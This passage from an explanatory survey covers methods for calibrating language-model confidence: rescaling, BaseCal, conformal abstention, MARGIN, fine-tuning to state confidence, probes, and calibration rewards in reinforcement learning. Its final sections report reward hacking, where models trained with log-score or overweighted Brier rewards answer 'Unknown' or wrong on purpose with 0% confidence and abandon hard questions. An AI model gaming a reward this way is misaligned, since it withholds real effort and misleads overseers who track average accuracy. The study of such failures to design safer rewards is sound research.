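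With two options and the logit gap as the score, temperature scaling is Platt scaling with $a = 1/T$ and $b = 0$. The extra parameter $b$ helps when a model is overconfident even at moderate confidence. If a model's answers at 50% confidence are right only 20% of the time, dividing the log odds by a temperature does nothing, because the log odds of 50% are zero, but adding $b$ can shift them.

Histogram binning doesn't assume any particular curve. The developer sorts the held-out answers into bins by confidence and computes the share of right answers in each bin:

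$$\theta_m = \frac{1}{|B_m|} \sum_{i \in B_m} y_i$$

Any new answer whose original confidence falls in bin $m$ then gets the confidence $\theta_m$. In the worked example above, replacing 0.95 with 0.8 and 0.75 with 0.4 was histogram binning, except that the same answers were used for fitting and scoring. Ten answers per bin are too few in practice, because if the true accuracy in a bin is 80%, the estimate from ten answers has a standard error of about 13 percentage points.

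### Why a temperature can't improve discrimination

If two answers to two-option questions have logit gaps $g_1 > g_2$, then $g_1/T > g_2/T$ for any positive $T$. Confidence rises with the gap, so the first answer keeps the higher confidence. The AUROC is therefore the same at every temperature. Platt scaling also leaves the AUROC unchanged when $a$ is positive, for the same reason.

A moderation team that sends the model's least confident 10% of decisions to human reviewers would therefore send the same ones before and after temperature scaling. The calibrated scores would still help the team decide how many decisions to review, because they can be used to estimate how often the model is wrong at each confidence level.

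Histogram binning can change AUROC because it gives all answers in a bin the same confidence, even if the original numbers ranked them correctly. *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) notes that corrections that create ties can change AUROC. Binning can also reverse the order of two bins, which improves the ranking if answers at 90% confidence really are right less often than answers at 70%.

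With more than two options, a temperature can also change how answers to different questions rank by confidence. Suppose that on one question the top option's logit leads three equal rivals by 3.2, and on another it leads one rival by 2, with the other two options far behind. The confidences are 89% and 88%. At a temperature of 2, they become 62% and 73%, because the three weak rivals together gain more than the single strong one. This reordering might improve or worsen discrimination, but the temperature isn't chosen for its effect on discrimination.

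These corrections also depend on the questions used to fit them, so they may not suit other questions. If only 60% of answers with a gap of 3 were right on harder questions, the best temperature for those questions would be about 7 instead of 2. In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026), temperature scaling only partly corrected the confidence of a preference-trained Mistral-7B on unfamiliar data, and the model's most confident answers remained overconfident.

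### Using the base model instead of labels

Labelled questions from the intended use may be expensive or unavailable. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) replaces them with a signal from the base model, which is often better calibrated than the assistant built from it.

The simpler version, BaseCal-ReEval, feeds the question and the assistant's answer into the base model and takes the average probability that the base model gives to the answer's tokens. This requires running a second model on every answer. BaseCal-Proj avoids most of that cost by learning to predict the base model's internal state from the assistant's:

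1. The assistant answers up to 10,000 questions, with no need for correct answers.
2. Both models process the same text, and the developer saves the list of numbers that each model's final layer produces for each token.
3. A single linear map learns to turn the assistant's numbers into the base model's by minimising the squared difference.
4. For a new answer, the base model's output layer converts the mapped numbers into token probabilities, whose average is the confidence.

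The assistant still writes its answers from its own unmodified state.

Tan and colleagues tested three assistants with seven or eight billion parameters on five question sets. Compared with the best earlier methods that need no labels, BaseCal-ReEval reduced ECE by an average of 43% and BaseCal-Proj by 35%. These are the ECEs for Llama 3.1 8B, with temperature scaling on labelled data for comparison:

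| Questions | Own token probability | BaseCal-ReEval | BaseCal-Proj | Temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.173 | 0.031 | 0.039 | 0.023 |
| Natural Questions | 0.453 | 0.246 | 0.249 | 0.046 |
| WebQuestions | 0.383 | 0.187 | 0.209 | 0.093 |
| SQuAD | 0.526 | 0.296 | 0.313 | 0.091 |
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 0.107 | 0.038 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

BaseCal nearly matches temperature scaling on TriviaQA and MMLU, but its calibration error remains large on the other three sets. Its confidence can be only as well calibrated as the probabilities the base model gives the assistant's answers, which were evidently much too high on those three sets. Larger base models did better. On TriviaQA, BaseCal-ReEval had an ECE of 0.112 with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and 0.044 with the 72-billion-parameter one.

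BaseCal-Proj also transferred well. When Tan and colleagues trained it on one question set and tested it on another, its average ECE hardly changed, while that of temperature scaling rose by 0.089. But temperature scaling started from a much lower error. For Llama 3.1 8B, its average ECE on the four free-form sets was 0.06, so the same rise would bring it to about 0.15, still below the roughly 0.20 for BaseCal-Proj. A developer with labels from a somewhat different set of questions may therefore still get better calibration by using them for temperature scaling.

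Unlike a temperature, the base model's probabilities can change how answers rank by confidence, so BaseCal could in principle improve discrimination. The evidence is mixed. On MMLU, BaseCal-ReEval had about the same ECE as temperature scaling but a much better Brier score (0.147 against 0.202), which suggests higher resolution. On TriviaQA, the Brier scores were nearly equal. Tan and colleagues also show that answers above any confidence threshold were more accurate with BaseCal, but lowering all the confidences could have the same effect, because fewer answers would pass the threshold.

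Agreement among a model's own answers can also replace labels. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) used it to reduce ECE from 0.14 to 0.08 when the language of the questions changed. However, a variant that started from token probabilities did worse than the raw probabilities when the type of mathematics problem changed.

### Setting an error limit with conformal methods

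*Conformal* methods use labelled examples to set a confidence threshold below which the system abstains, and they provide a guarantee about its errors. *Pause and Reflect* (Gu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) applied one to reasoning models. The model attempts each problem 16 times, and a second model scores the attempts. The confidence is the winning answer's share of the vote, with better-scored attempts counting for more. The system gives that answer if the share exceeds a threshold $\lambda$ and otherwise abstains.

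The developer picks a limit $\alpha$ on the share of questions that the system answers wrongly. With $n$ labelled questions, the threshold is the lowest $\lambda$ for which

$$\text{wrong answers given} \le (n+1)\alpha - 1$$

For 200 labelled questions and a limit of 10%, this allows 19 wrong answers.

The guarantee relies on *exchangeability*, which means that the labelled questions and the new one are equally likely to have arrived in any order. Random draws from a single source are exchangeable. If we also knew the new question's outcome, we could choose the lowest threshold that allows at most $(n+1)\alpha$ wrong answers among all $n+1$ questions. Each question is equally likely to be the new one, so the new one would be among the wrong answers with probability at most $\alpha$. The actual rule has to work without that outcome, so it subtracts one from the allowance in case the new answer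 is wrong. Its threshold is therefore at least as high, and the limit still holds.

This works however poor the confidence is, but a system with poor discrimination has to abstain on many questions it would have got right. The limit applies to errors as a share of all questions, including those on which the system abstains. With a 10% limit on the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions, Qwen3-8B answered 55% of the questions and was wrong on 9.4% of the total, or about 17% of the answers it gave. The guarantee also holds only on average over possible sets of labelled questions. In 40% of the random splits that Gu and colleagues tried on these problems, the error rate exceeded 10%.

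They then broke exchangeability by choosing the threshold on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and testing on MATH. The limit was again 10%:

| Model | Errors with 200 GSM8K labels | Questions answered | Errors with 25 MATH labels | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B | 40.9% | 99% | 6.1% | 19% |
| R1-Qwen-1.5B | 26.1% | 86% | 8.4% | 41% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 7.3% | 70% | 5.4% | 62% |

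Qwen3-1.7B stayed under the limit, probably because it was about equally accurate on both sets. Gemma was right on 91% of GSM8K but only 59% of MATH, so a threshold that let through almost all its answers on GSM8K did the same on MATH. When the threshold was set on MATH and applied to GSM8K, Gemma answered only 9% of the questions, even though it would have got most of the rest right.

Using 25 labelled questions from the new set brought the error back within the limit in every case, but the system abstained much more often. With 25 labels, the formula allows only one wrong answer, or 4% of the sample, well below the 10% limit. With 50 or 100 labels, it allows 8% or 9%, and the average error for R1-Qwen-1.5B on MATH was slightly over the limit, at 11.6% and 11.3%. These excesses are consistent with chance variation between samples. With fewer than 9 labels for a 10% limit, or 19 for a 5%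 limit, the system has to abstain on every question.

A developer without new labels can try giving more weight to old examples that resemble the new questions. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) explains that this is valid only if similar old and new questions are equally likely to have a given label, and the old examples cover every kind of new question. A guarantee can also fail if the developer changes how the model runs, even when the questions stay the same. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) tested a related method that returns a set of options meant to contain the right one 90% of the time. Across eight small models, the sets contained the right option 90.2% of the time under the settings used for calibration, but the guarantee didn't carry over to other settings.

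### Recalibrating during use

If a system keeps receiving feedback on whether its answers were right, it can keep adjusting how it corrects its confidence. *MARGIN* (Armstrong, 2026) does this for a coordinator that collects answers and stated confidence from several models and chooses among them.

MARGIN divides confidence into three bands and keeps two running averages for each model and band: the accuracy $\hat a$ and the stated confidence $\bar c$. After an answer with confidence $c$ and outcome $y$, it updates both:

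$$\hat a \leftarrow 0.96\,\hat a + 0.04\,y, \qquad \bar c \leftarrow 0.96\,\bar c + 0.04\,c$$

The weights on old answers shrink steadily, so the averages mostly reflect the last 25 or so answers in that band. MARGIN then multiplies each new confidence by $\hat a / \bar c$, the ratio of average accuracy to average stated confidence. If a model's recent answers in the band had an average confidence of 0.90 and 60% were right, a new confidence of 0.90 becomes 0.60. When a band has few answers, MARGIN gives more weight to the model's overall ratio.

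Armstrong tested nine models on an abrupt change from HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, to the much harder BigCodeBench. The stated confidence had an ECE of 0.668 on BigCodeBench, which MARGIN reduced to 0.130 and an online version of Platt scaling, which also learned from every outcome, reduced to 0.153. After a change from science to business questions, the ECE was 0.187 for stated confidence, 0.029 for MARGIN and 0.032 for online Platt scaling, but the difference between the two methods was too small to be conclusive. These scores include the period in which the methods were learning from the new outcomes, so they don't show how well the methods would transfer without labels, only how well they recover when labels are available.

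MARGIN's advantage over some other competitors may come mainly from its shorter memory. Three of them averaged over each model's last 200 answers, but BigCodeBench had only 144 usable tasks, so their averages still included HumanEval results at the end of the test. When Armstrong gave MARGIN a similarly long memory, its ECE rose to 0.47. When every method started on BigCodeBench with no history, four of the five competitors, including all three with the 200-answer memory, had a lower ECE than MARGIN.

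MARGIN corrects each model's confidence separately, so it can better distinguish between models even though it barely reorders any one model's answers. In a separate test with 18 models on BigCodeBench, Armstrong compared pairs in which one model was right and the other wrong. The right model had the higher stated confidence 42% of the time, counting ties as half, and the higher corrected confidence 63% of the time. Weighting votes by corrected confidence raised the share of tasks on which the coordinator chose a correct program from 14% to 28%.

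However, those experiments checked every model's answer. When Armstrong checked only the answer of the model with the highest corrected confidence, MARGIN's ECE after the switch to BigCodeBench rose by 0.30 to 0.34. A business that runs only its chosen program would get the same limited feedback unless it also tested some of the other models' programs.

### Labels and access

| Method | Labels | Access |
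|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | Held-out questions with correct answers | Logits or the probability of every option |
| Platt scaling, histogram binning | Held-out answers marked right or wrong | Any confidence number, including a stated one |
| BaseCal-ReEval | None | A base model that can score the assistant's text |
| BaseCal-Proj | None, but thousands of unlabelled questions | Internal states of both models for training, then the assistant's states and the base model's output layer |
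| Conformal error limit | At least $1/\alpha - 1$ labelled questions from the intended use, and preferably many more | Any confidence number; vote shares need only repeated answers |
| MARGIN | A continuing supply of outcomes, ideally for every model's answers | Stated confidence |

For a closed model that returns only text, BaseCal is therefore unavailable, and the remaining choices all need labels.

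## Supervised fine-tuning to state confidence

Rescaling corrects a confidence number after the model has produced it. Fine-tuning can teach the model to state a better number, but supervised fine-tuning needs examples of the desired output, and no dataset contains the right confidence. An answer key shows that an answer is wrong, but not whether the model should have given it 20% or 60% confidence.

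Training a model to write "100%" after right answers and "0%" after wrong ones would not teach it to write "70%" when it has a 70% chance of being right. Ordinary SFT uses a log score, so the model would instead learn to write "100%" 70% of the time and "0%" otherwise.

*Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) grouped questions by type and used the model's accuracy on each type as the target confidence for every question of that type. *ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) points out that this assumes all questions in a group are equally hard. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) studied measures of confidence that don't require the model to state a number. One, P(True), is the probability the model gives to "true" when asked whether its answer is correct. Another, P(IK), short for "I know", estimates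 from the question alone whether the model will answer correctly.

### Turning agreement into a target

Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, set a separate target for each question, based on how much the model's own answers agree:

1. Sample ten answers to each training question.
2. Find the most common answer and the share of samples that gave it. For short free-text answers, a second model first groups the ones that mean the same thing.
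3. Take all the questions with the same level of agreement and compute how often the most common answer is right.
4. Use that accuracy as the target confidence, after adding a random number between −0.05 and 0.05.
5. Fine-tune the model to give its most common answer followed by the target confidence.

For example, suppose the question is what causes the colours in a soap bubble, and eight of the ten samples give the right answer, interference. If the most common answer is right on only 35% of the questions with 8/10 agreement, the target is about 0.35. With random noise of 0.02, the training example contains the answer interference and a confidence of 0.37. If eight samples had instead given refraction, the example would have taught the model to answer refraction, also with a confidence of about 0.35.

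Correct answers affect the training only through step 3, which is histogram binning applied to agreement. The training doesn't teach the model which answers are right, so its accuracy should stay about the same. After training, the model can state its confidence with a single answer, without sampling ten.

The targets are based on output consistency, so they share its failure to detect systematic errors. All of a model's unanimous answers get about the same target, whether right or wrong.

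### Results on familiar and new subjects

Steyvers and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B on 2,000 questions each from GSM8K and MMLU-Pro (college-level multiple choice), and 800 from TriviaQA (general knowledge). Before training, both models mostly stated confidences of 0.85 to 0.95.

On new questions from the dataset it had trained on, GPT-4.1-mini's ECE fell by an average of 0.57 and its AUROC rose by 0.17. On GSM8K, ECE fell from 0.75 to 0.04 and AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.76. Average accuracy rose by one percentage point, which is within noise.

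They also trained each model on all three datasets together and tested it on three others: TruthfulQA, MetaMedQA (medical cases) and LegalBench (legal reasoning). The table gives scores before and after this combined training:

| Test set | GPT-4.1-mini: ECE | GPT-4.1-mini: AUROC | Llama 3.1 70B: ECE | Llama 3.1 70B: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.61 → 0.04 | 0.52 → 0.67 | 0.54 → 0.06 | 0.51 → 0.71 |
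| GSM8K | 0.75 → 0.06 | 0.53 → 0.77 | 0.66 → 0.05 | 0.62 → 0.84 |
| TriviaQA | 0.42 → 0.08 | 0.75 → 0.86 | 0.27 → 0.08 | 0.73 → 0.76 |
| TruthfulQA (not in training) | 0.10 → 0.18 | 0.67 → 0.73 | 0.08 → 0.18 | 0.66 → 0.67 |
| MetaMedQA (not in training) | 0.23 → 0.18 | 0.71 → 0.75 | 0.27 → 0.09 | 0.54 → 0.71 |
| LegalBench (not in training) | 0.33 → 0.20 | 0.58 → 0.63 | 0.34 → 0.08 | 0.60 → 0.64 |

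The drop in ECE on the first three sets is partly due to how Steyvers and colleagues built them. They removed many questions on which all ten samples agreed, to better represent other levels of agreement. On GSM8K, this cut the accuracy of GPT-4.1-mini's most common answer from 46% to 23%. The model's average confidence before training was about 0.96, so its ECE on the full dataset would still have been large, but closer to 0.5 than to 0.75.

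The improvement in AUROC is more impressive, because lowering every confidence couldn't have produced it. On the same three test sets, agreement among ten samples from GPT-4.1-mini had AUROCs of 0.71, 0.80 and 0.79. After separate training on each dataset, the confidence stated with a single answer reached 0.68, 0.76 and 0.83.

On the three new subjects, GPT-4.1-mini's ECE fell by an average of only 0.03 and its AUROC rose by 0.05. Both models became less well calibrated on TruthfulQA, perhaps because they became underconfident. They were wrong on most of the MMLU-Pro and GSM8K questions used in training, so they may have learned partly that their answers are usually wrong, but they answered about 80% of TruthfulQA correctly.

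Training on a single dataset was riskier. GPT-4.1-mini trained only on TriviaQA still had an ECE of 0.38 on GSM8K, and its accuracy there fell from 21% to 6%. Training a model on its own answers evidently doesn't always preserve its accuracy on other tasks.

Steyvers and colleagues then repeated the training without step 3, using the raw agreement as the target. AUROC hardly changed, but ECE on new questions from the same datasets was 0.27 higher on average. On GSM8K, it rose from 0.04 to 0.37. This is expected if higher agreement generally means higher accuracy, because the mapping then changes the numbers but mostly keeps their order, much as Platt scaling does. Removing the random noise made no clear difference to ECE or AUROC, but the model then used only 12 different confidence values on TriviaQA instead of 81.

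### Rating one answer and comparing two

A model that has learned to estimate its chance of being right should also be better at judging which of two questions it is more likely to answer correctly. Steyvers and colleagues tested this by showing the model two questions, asking which it was more confident about, and having it answer both. They also trained separate copies of the model on this task to pick the question with higher agreement.

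Training GPT-4.1-mini to compare pairs of questions improved its comparisons. On new questions from the training datasets, it chose the question with higher agreement 12 percentage points more often. When it answered only one question in a pair correctly, it chose that question 5 points more often. On the three new subjects, these gains were 7 and 5 points, respectively.

Neither kind of training reliably helped with the other task. On the new subjects, a model trained on comparisons had the same average ECE as before training when it rated single answers, and its AUROC was 0.02 lower. A model trained on ratings was no better at picking the question it would get right.

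Steyvers and colleagues conclude that the model learns rating and comparing as separate routines, but the two may still draw on the same information. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4.1-mini picked the question it would get right in 75% of the GSM8K pairs, while its stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.53. The pairs were easier because the two questions always differed in agreement, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole gap. The model apparently had information about its own accuracy that it could use when comparing questions but not when stating a number.

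Training on both tasks together improved ratings more than training on ratings alone. It lowered GPT-4.1-mini's average ECE on the new subjects by another 0.04 and raised its AUROC by another 0.03, and Llama 3.1 70B improved by similar amounts. GPT-4.1-mini also got better at comparisons, agreeing with the sampled answers in 73% of pairs instead of 67%, but Llama got worse, falling from 69% to 66%. Joint training seems to have used more examples, so some of the benefit may come from the extra data rather than from combining the tasks.

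### ConfTuner

ConfTuner needs only one answer per question, marked right or wrong, and no agreement targets. It changes the training loss so that it is lowest when the model states the true probability that its answer is right.

Suppose the model can state any confidence $i/N$ for $i = 0, \dots, N$. At the point where it writes the number, ConfTuner reads the probability $q_i$ of each of these options, rescaled to sum to one. With $y = 1$ for a right answer and $y = 0$ for a wrong one, the loss is

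$$\ell = \sum_{i=0}^{N} q_i \left( y - \frac{i}{N} \right)^2$$

This is the Brier score the model would get on average if it sampled its confidence from $q$. The expected Brier score rises with the squared distance between the stated confidence and the true probability, so the model minimises this loss by putting all its probability on the available value closest to the true probability. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, always stating 70% gives an expected loss of 0.21, and always stating 100% gives 0.30. Stating 100% seven times in ten and 0% otherwise, as the shortcut with a log score would train it to do, gives 0.42.

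Li and colleagues trained three models on 2,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining several facts. They tested them on new HotpotQA questions and on GSM8K, TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions with unstated reasoning steps). The scores for the four other sets are averages:

| Model | HotpotQA: ECE | Other four: ECE | HotpotQA: AUROC | Other four: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
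| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.480 → 0.041 | 0.226 → 0.125 | 0.69 → 0.74 | 0.57 → 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.631 → 0.421 | 0.315 → 0.254 | 0.69 → 0.72 | 0.60 → 0.68 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.677 → 0.103 | 0.380 → 0.210 | 0.52 → 0.79 | 0.52 → 0.65 |

Qwen2.5 7B remained badly overconfident even on the kind of question it was trained on. The loss is lowest at the right confidence, but training isn't guaranteed to reach that minimum.

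The training data also mattered. When Li and colleagues trained Llama on GSM8K instead of HotpotQA, its ECE fell to 0.075 on GSM8K but only to 0.231 on HotpotQA. The HotpotQA figure is less than half the original error, but more than five times the error after training on HotpotQA itself.

ConfTuner transferred well between ways of expressing confidence. Training Llama on percentages raised its average AUROC with the labels "high", "medium" and "low" from 0.57 to 0.65. Its hedges in ordinary prose also improved, as measured by the probabilities GPT-4o judged them to convey. Steyvers and colleagues found much weaker transfer between tasks, but switching to comparing two questions is a bigger change than replacing "90%" with "high".

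Accuracy often fell slightly after fine-tuning. Llama's accuracy on HotpotQA went from 36.2% to 33.2%, and Ministral's on StrategyQA from 67.7% to 62.0%, although Ministral gained 5 points on TruthfulQA. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports similar losses from two other SFT methods on Llama 3.1 8B. Accuracy across five question sets fell from 24.5% to 21.1% with one and 22.4% with the other. Both methods reduced ECE from 0.36 to just over 0.20, but temperature scaling reduced it to 0.185 without changing any answers. If calibration is the only goal, SFT therefore isn't always worth the extra work, though these two methods used different training targets from those of Steyvers and colleagues.

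### Evidence for an existing internal signal

Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples can noticeably improve the calibration of a model's stated confidence without making its answers more accurate. One explanation is that the model already contained information about its likely errors, and training taught it to report that information.

Most of the information that ConfTuner used to rank answers was apparently available before training. Li and colleagues provide some of the most direct evidence, although they designed their experiment to compare methods. They left the Llama model unchanged and trained only a single linear layer to predict confidence from its final internal state. When this layer started as a copy of the model's own output layer, its average AUROC was 0.66, compared with 0.67 for ConfTuner.

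In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) used similar linear *probes*, simple formulas fitted to predict something from a model's internal state. On held-out questions, a probe of the base Qwen2.5 7B model explained up to 55% of the variation in how often the model was right over 50 attempts, even though nobody had asked the model about its confidence. Another probe explained up to 85% of the variation in stated confidence. The two probes relied on almost unrelated directions in the model's internal state, with a cosine similarity below 0.04, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no overlap.

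Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has the information but doesn't use it when stating its confidence. The low similarity is weaker support for this than it seems, because probes that point in different directions can still make correlated predictions. In a stronger test, they shifted the model's internal state so that its stated confidence matched the first probe's estimate, and calibration error fell by a factor of four to seven.

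*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in reasoning. After researchers corrupted part of a model's chain of reasoning, a probe could detect the corruption, but the model's stated confidence mostly reflected whether the final answer looked plausible.

Stated confidence is related to the model's internal processing. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, traced it through Gemma 3 27B. Information about confidence appeared at the line break just after the answer, around layers 21 to 25, and reached the position where the model states its confidence around layers 30 to 35. When they replaced the internal state at the line break after a high-confidence answer with one from a low-confidence answer, the model stated lower confidence. The stored information also explained differences in stated confidence that token probabilities did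 not. But Gemma's ratings had an AUROC of only 0.71, so the stored information is an imperfect guide to whether an answer is correct.

Guo, Gu and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after training that reduced its ECE from 0.383 to 0.049. Before training, the final layers produced high stated confidence for right and wrong answers alike. Afterwards, they produced low confidence for many wrong answers. The overall arrangement of internal states at the point where the model writes its confidence hardly changed. In contrast, training the model to flag uncertainty in the middle of its reasoning altered the later layers considerably, even though the weights moved by a similar amount.

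They conclude that confidence training sharpens a signal the model already had. This fits the probing results, but they trained the model with reinforcement learning, so SFT may work differently. Their similarity measure compares the overall arrangement of internal states, so it could miss a small new component that matters only for confidence. They also tried to locate the mechanism by swapping internal states at single positions, but they describe the results as suggestive rather than definitive.

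### Self-knowledge or question difficulty

A probe that predicts a model's errors may be detecting which questions are hard for most models, rather than anything specific to that model. An internal state that represents a question well will also carry information about its difficulty.

In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B to predict their own and each other's success on MMLU. Given only the question, each model predicted the other's success about as accurately as the other predicted its own. In one comparison, the two models' predictions of Llama's success were right 77.6% and 78.2% of the time. This is weak evidence, because Llama answered 78.3% of MMLU correctly, so always predicting success would be about as accurate.

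In a better test, the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the records of eight different models. It predicted each model's errors better than predictors trained only on that model's records, with an average AUROC 0.041 higher, although both approaches used the same amount of data. Much of what a model needs to learn about its errors therefore seems to apply to other models too.

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer correctly, using either its own internal state or another model's. Across all questions, the model's own state gave little or no advantage. But the models they compared were both right or both wrong on 75% to 80% of questions, so a probe could do well by predicting the other model's success. When they tested the same probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong,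 the model's own state had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions and none in mathematics.

Ashuach and colleagues suggest that the factual advantage comes from a model's memory of particular facts. The result for mathematics is harder to interpret because they read the internal state at the end of the question, when a model may have little specific information about whether it will solve the problem. It may acquire more as it works. Li and colleagues found that Llama's confidence was better calibrated and had a higher AUROC when the model answered before stating its confidence, so some useful information seems to emerge while a model answers.

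There is therefore good evidence that models contain a usable signal, but much of that signal may be about the question rather than the model's own knowledge. Researchers could test this for SFT by training one model on agreement targets computed from another model's answers. If its stated confidence improved as much as it does with targets from its own answers, the training would mainly be teaching it which questions are hard.

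The distinction matters for new subjects, since a model that has learned which trivia questions are hard may be poor at identifying hard legal questions. The predictors that Xiao, Patil and colleagues trained worked well on new models but less well on new datasets. Their rankings carried over better than their probabilities, which needed recalibration with about 5% of the new dataset. Steyvers and colleagues similarly found better discrimination but worse calibration on TruthfulQA. A developer who moves a fine-tuned model to a new subject will therefore probably need some labelled questions from that subject.

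## Rewarding calibrated confidence with reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning doesn't need a target confidence for each question, because it can score whatever confidence the model states. RLVR scores only the answer, so a model loses nothing by stating 100% every time. Damani and colleagues added a score for the confidence and called the method *reinforcement learning with calibration rewards* (RLCR). The model reasons about the question, gives an answer, writes a short analysis of what might be wrong with it, and states a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. With $y = 1$ for a right answer and $y = 0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

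$$R = y - (q - y)^2$$

The second term is the Brier score for a single answer. At 100% confidence, the reward is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. At 50%, the rewards are 0.75 and −0.25.

### Why the reward favours accurate answers

A reward for calibration might teach a model to answer badly on purpose, because a model that gives a nonsense answer and states 0% confidence in it is perfectly calibrated.

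Suppose an answer has a probability $p$ of being right. The expected Brier score is $(q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$, so the expected reward is

$$p - (q-p)^2 - p(1-p) = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

Whatever the answer, the best confidence to state is $q = p$. The expected reward is then $p^2$, which rises with $p$, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average, while deliberate nonsense stated with 0% confidence earns nothing.

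### When a wrong answer pays better

Replacing the Brier score with the log score breaks this, even though both are proper scoring rules. A right answer now earns $1 + \ln q$ and a wrong one $\ln(1-q)$. The best confidence is still $p$, but the expected reward at that confidence is

$$p + p \ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p) = p - H(p)$$

where $H(p)$ is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty that peaks at $p = 0.5$. For an answer with a 50% chance of being right, the expected reward is 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence near zero earns almost exactly 0, which is better. The expected reward is negative for every $p$ below about 0.65, so the model gains by giving up on any question that it has less than a 65% chance of getting right.

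Giving the Brier score too much weight causes the same problem. If its weight is 2, the expected reward is $2p^2 - p$, which is negative below $p = 0.5$:

| Chance of being right | RLCR | Brier score with weight 2 | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 30% | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 70% | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, worked out which rewards avoid this kind of exploitation. Let $f(c)$ be the reward for a right answer with confidence $c$, and $g(c)$ the reward for a wrong one. Honest confidence and honest effort are both optimal if and only if

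$$\frac{f'(c)}{c-1} = \frac{g'(c)}{c} \le 0 \quad \text{for all } c \in (0,1), \qquad \text{and} \qquad f(0) \ge g(0)$$

where $f(0)$ and $g(0)$ are the limits as confidence approaches zero.

The condition on the slopes makes the reward a proper scoring rule. It also means that higher confidence never lowers the reward for a right answer or raises it for a wrong one.

The condition at zero removes the incentive to answer badly. At honest confidence, the expected reward is $p f(p) + (1-p) g(p)$. Its derivative is $f(p) - g(p)$, because the terms containing $f'$ and $g'$ cancel. A higher chance of being right therefore never lowers the expected reward if a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one given with the same confidence. Since $f$ never falls and $g$ never rises as confidence increases, this holds at every confidence level if it holds at zero.

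RLCR only just passes, because right and wrong answers both earn 0 at zero confidence. If the Brier score had a weight of 2, a right answer at zero confidence would earn −1, while a wrong one would still earn 0. With the log score, the reward for a right answer falls without limit as confidence approaches zero. RLVR also passes, but its reward doesn't depend on confidence, so reporting confidence honestly earns no more than any other policy.

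A developer can reduce the log score's weight and set a minimum on the confidence the model can state, so that the model never gains by answering badly. With a weight of $1/\ln 202$, or about 0.19, that minimum is 1/203, the confidence at which right and wrong answers earn the same reward.

### Exploitation in experiments

Damani and colleagues first tested the log score on an artificial task. The model saw up to five random draws from an unknown distribution over five outcomes and had to predict the next one, or it could give an invalid answer with 0% confidence. With the log score, the model learned to give the invalid answer almost every time, so it had perfect calibration but zero accuracy. With the Brier score, it was right 34.4% of the time and had an ECE of 0.02.

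Tan, Lin and colleagues found the same behaviour on realistic questions. They trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on a version of HotpotQA with some of the source paragraphs removed, so that many questions lacked the necessary evidence. The table gives accuracy by difficulty:

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only (RLVR) | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
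| Correctness and Brier score with weight 2 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness and log score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Correctness and log score with weight 0.19 | 62.7% | 42.0% | 20.9% |
| Brier score only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

As the theory predicts, the log score did more damage than the heavier Brier score, and both did proportionally more damage on harder questions. By the end of training, the model sometimes replied "Unknown" with 0% confidence. A developer who watches only average accuracy could miss this, because accuracy on easy questions may rise while the model stops trying to answer hard ones.

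The theory doesn't predict when a model will learn the exploit. On DeepMath, a set of difficult math problems, both unsafe rewards reduced accuracy to almost zero at every difficulty. On Big-Math, a larger math collection, the heavier Brier score did almost no damage, even on hard problems that the model solved only about 32% of the time. Damani and colleagues also saw no collapse when they trained a 7-billion-parameter model with the log score on a similar version of HotpotQA, where its accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 62.1% for RLCR.

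### Rewards that lean towards over- or underconfidence

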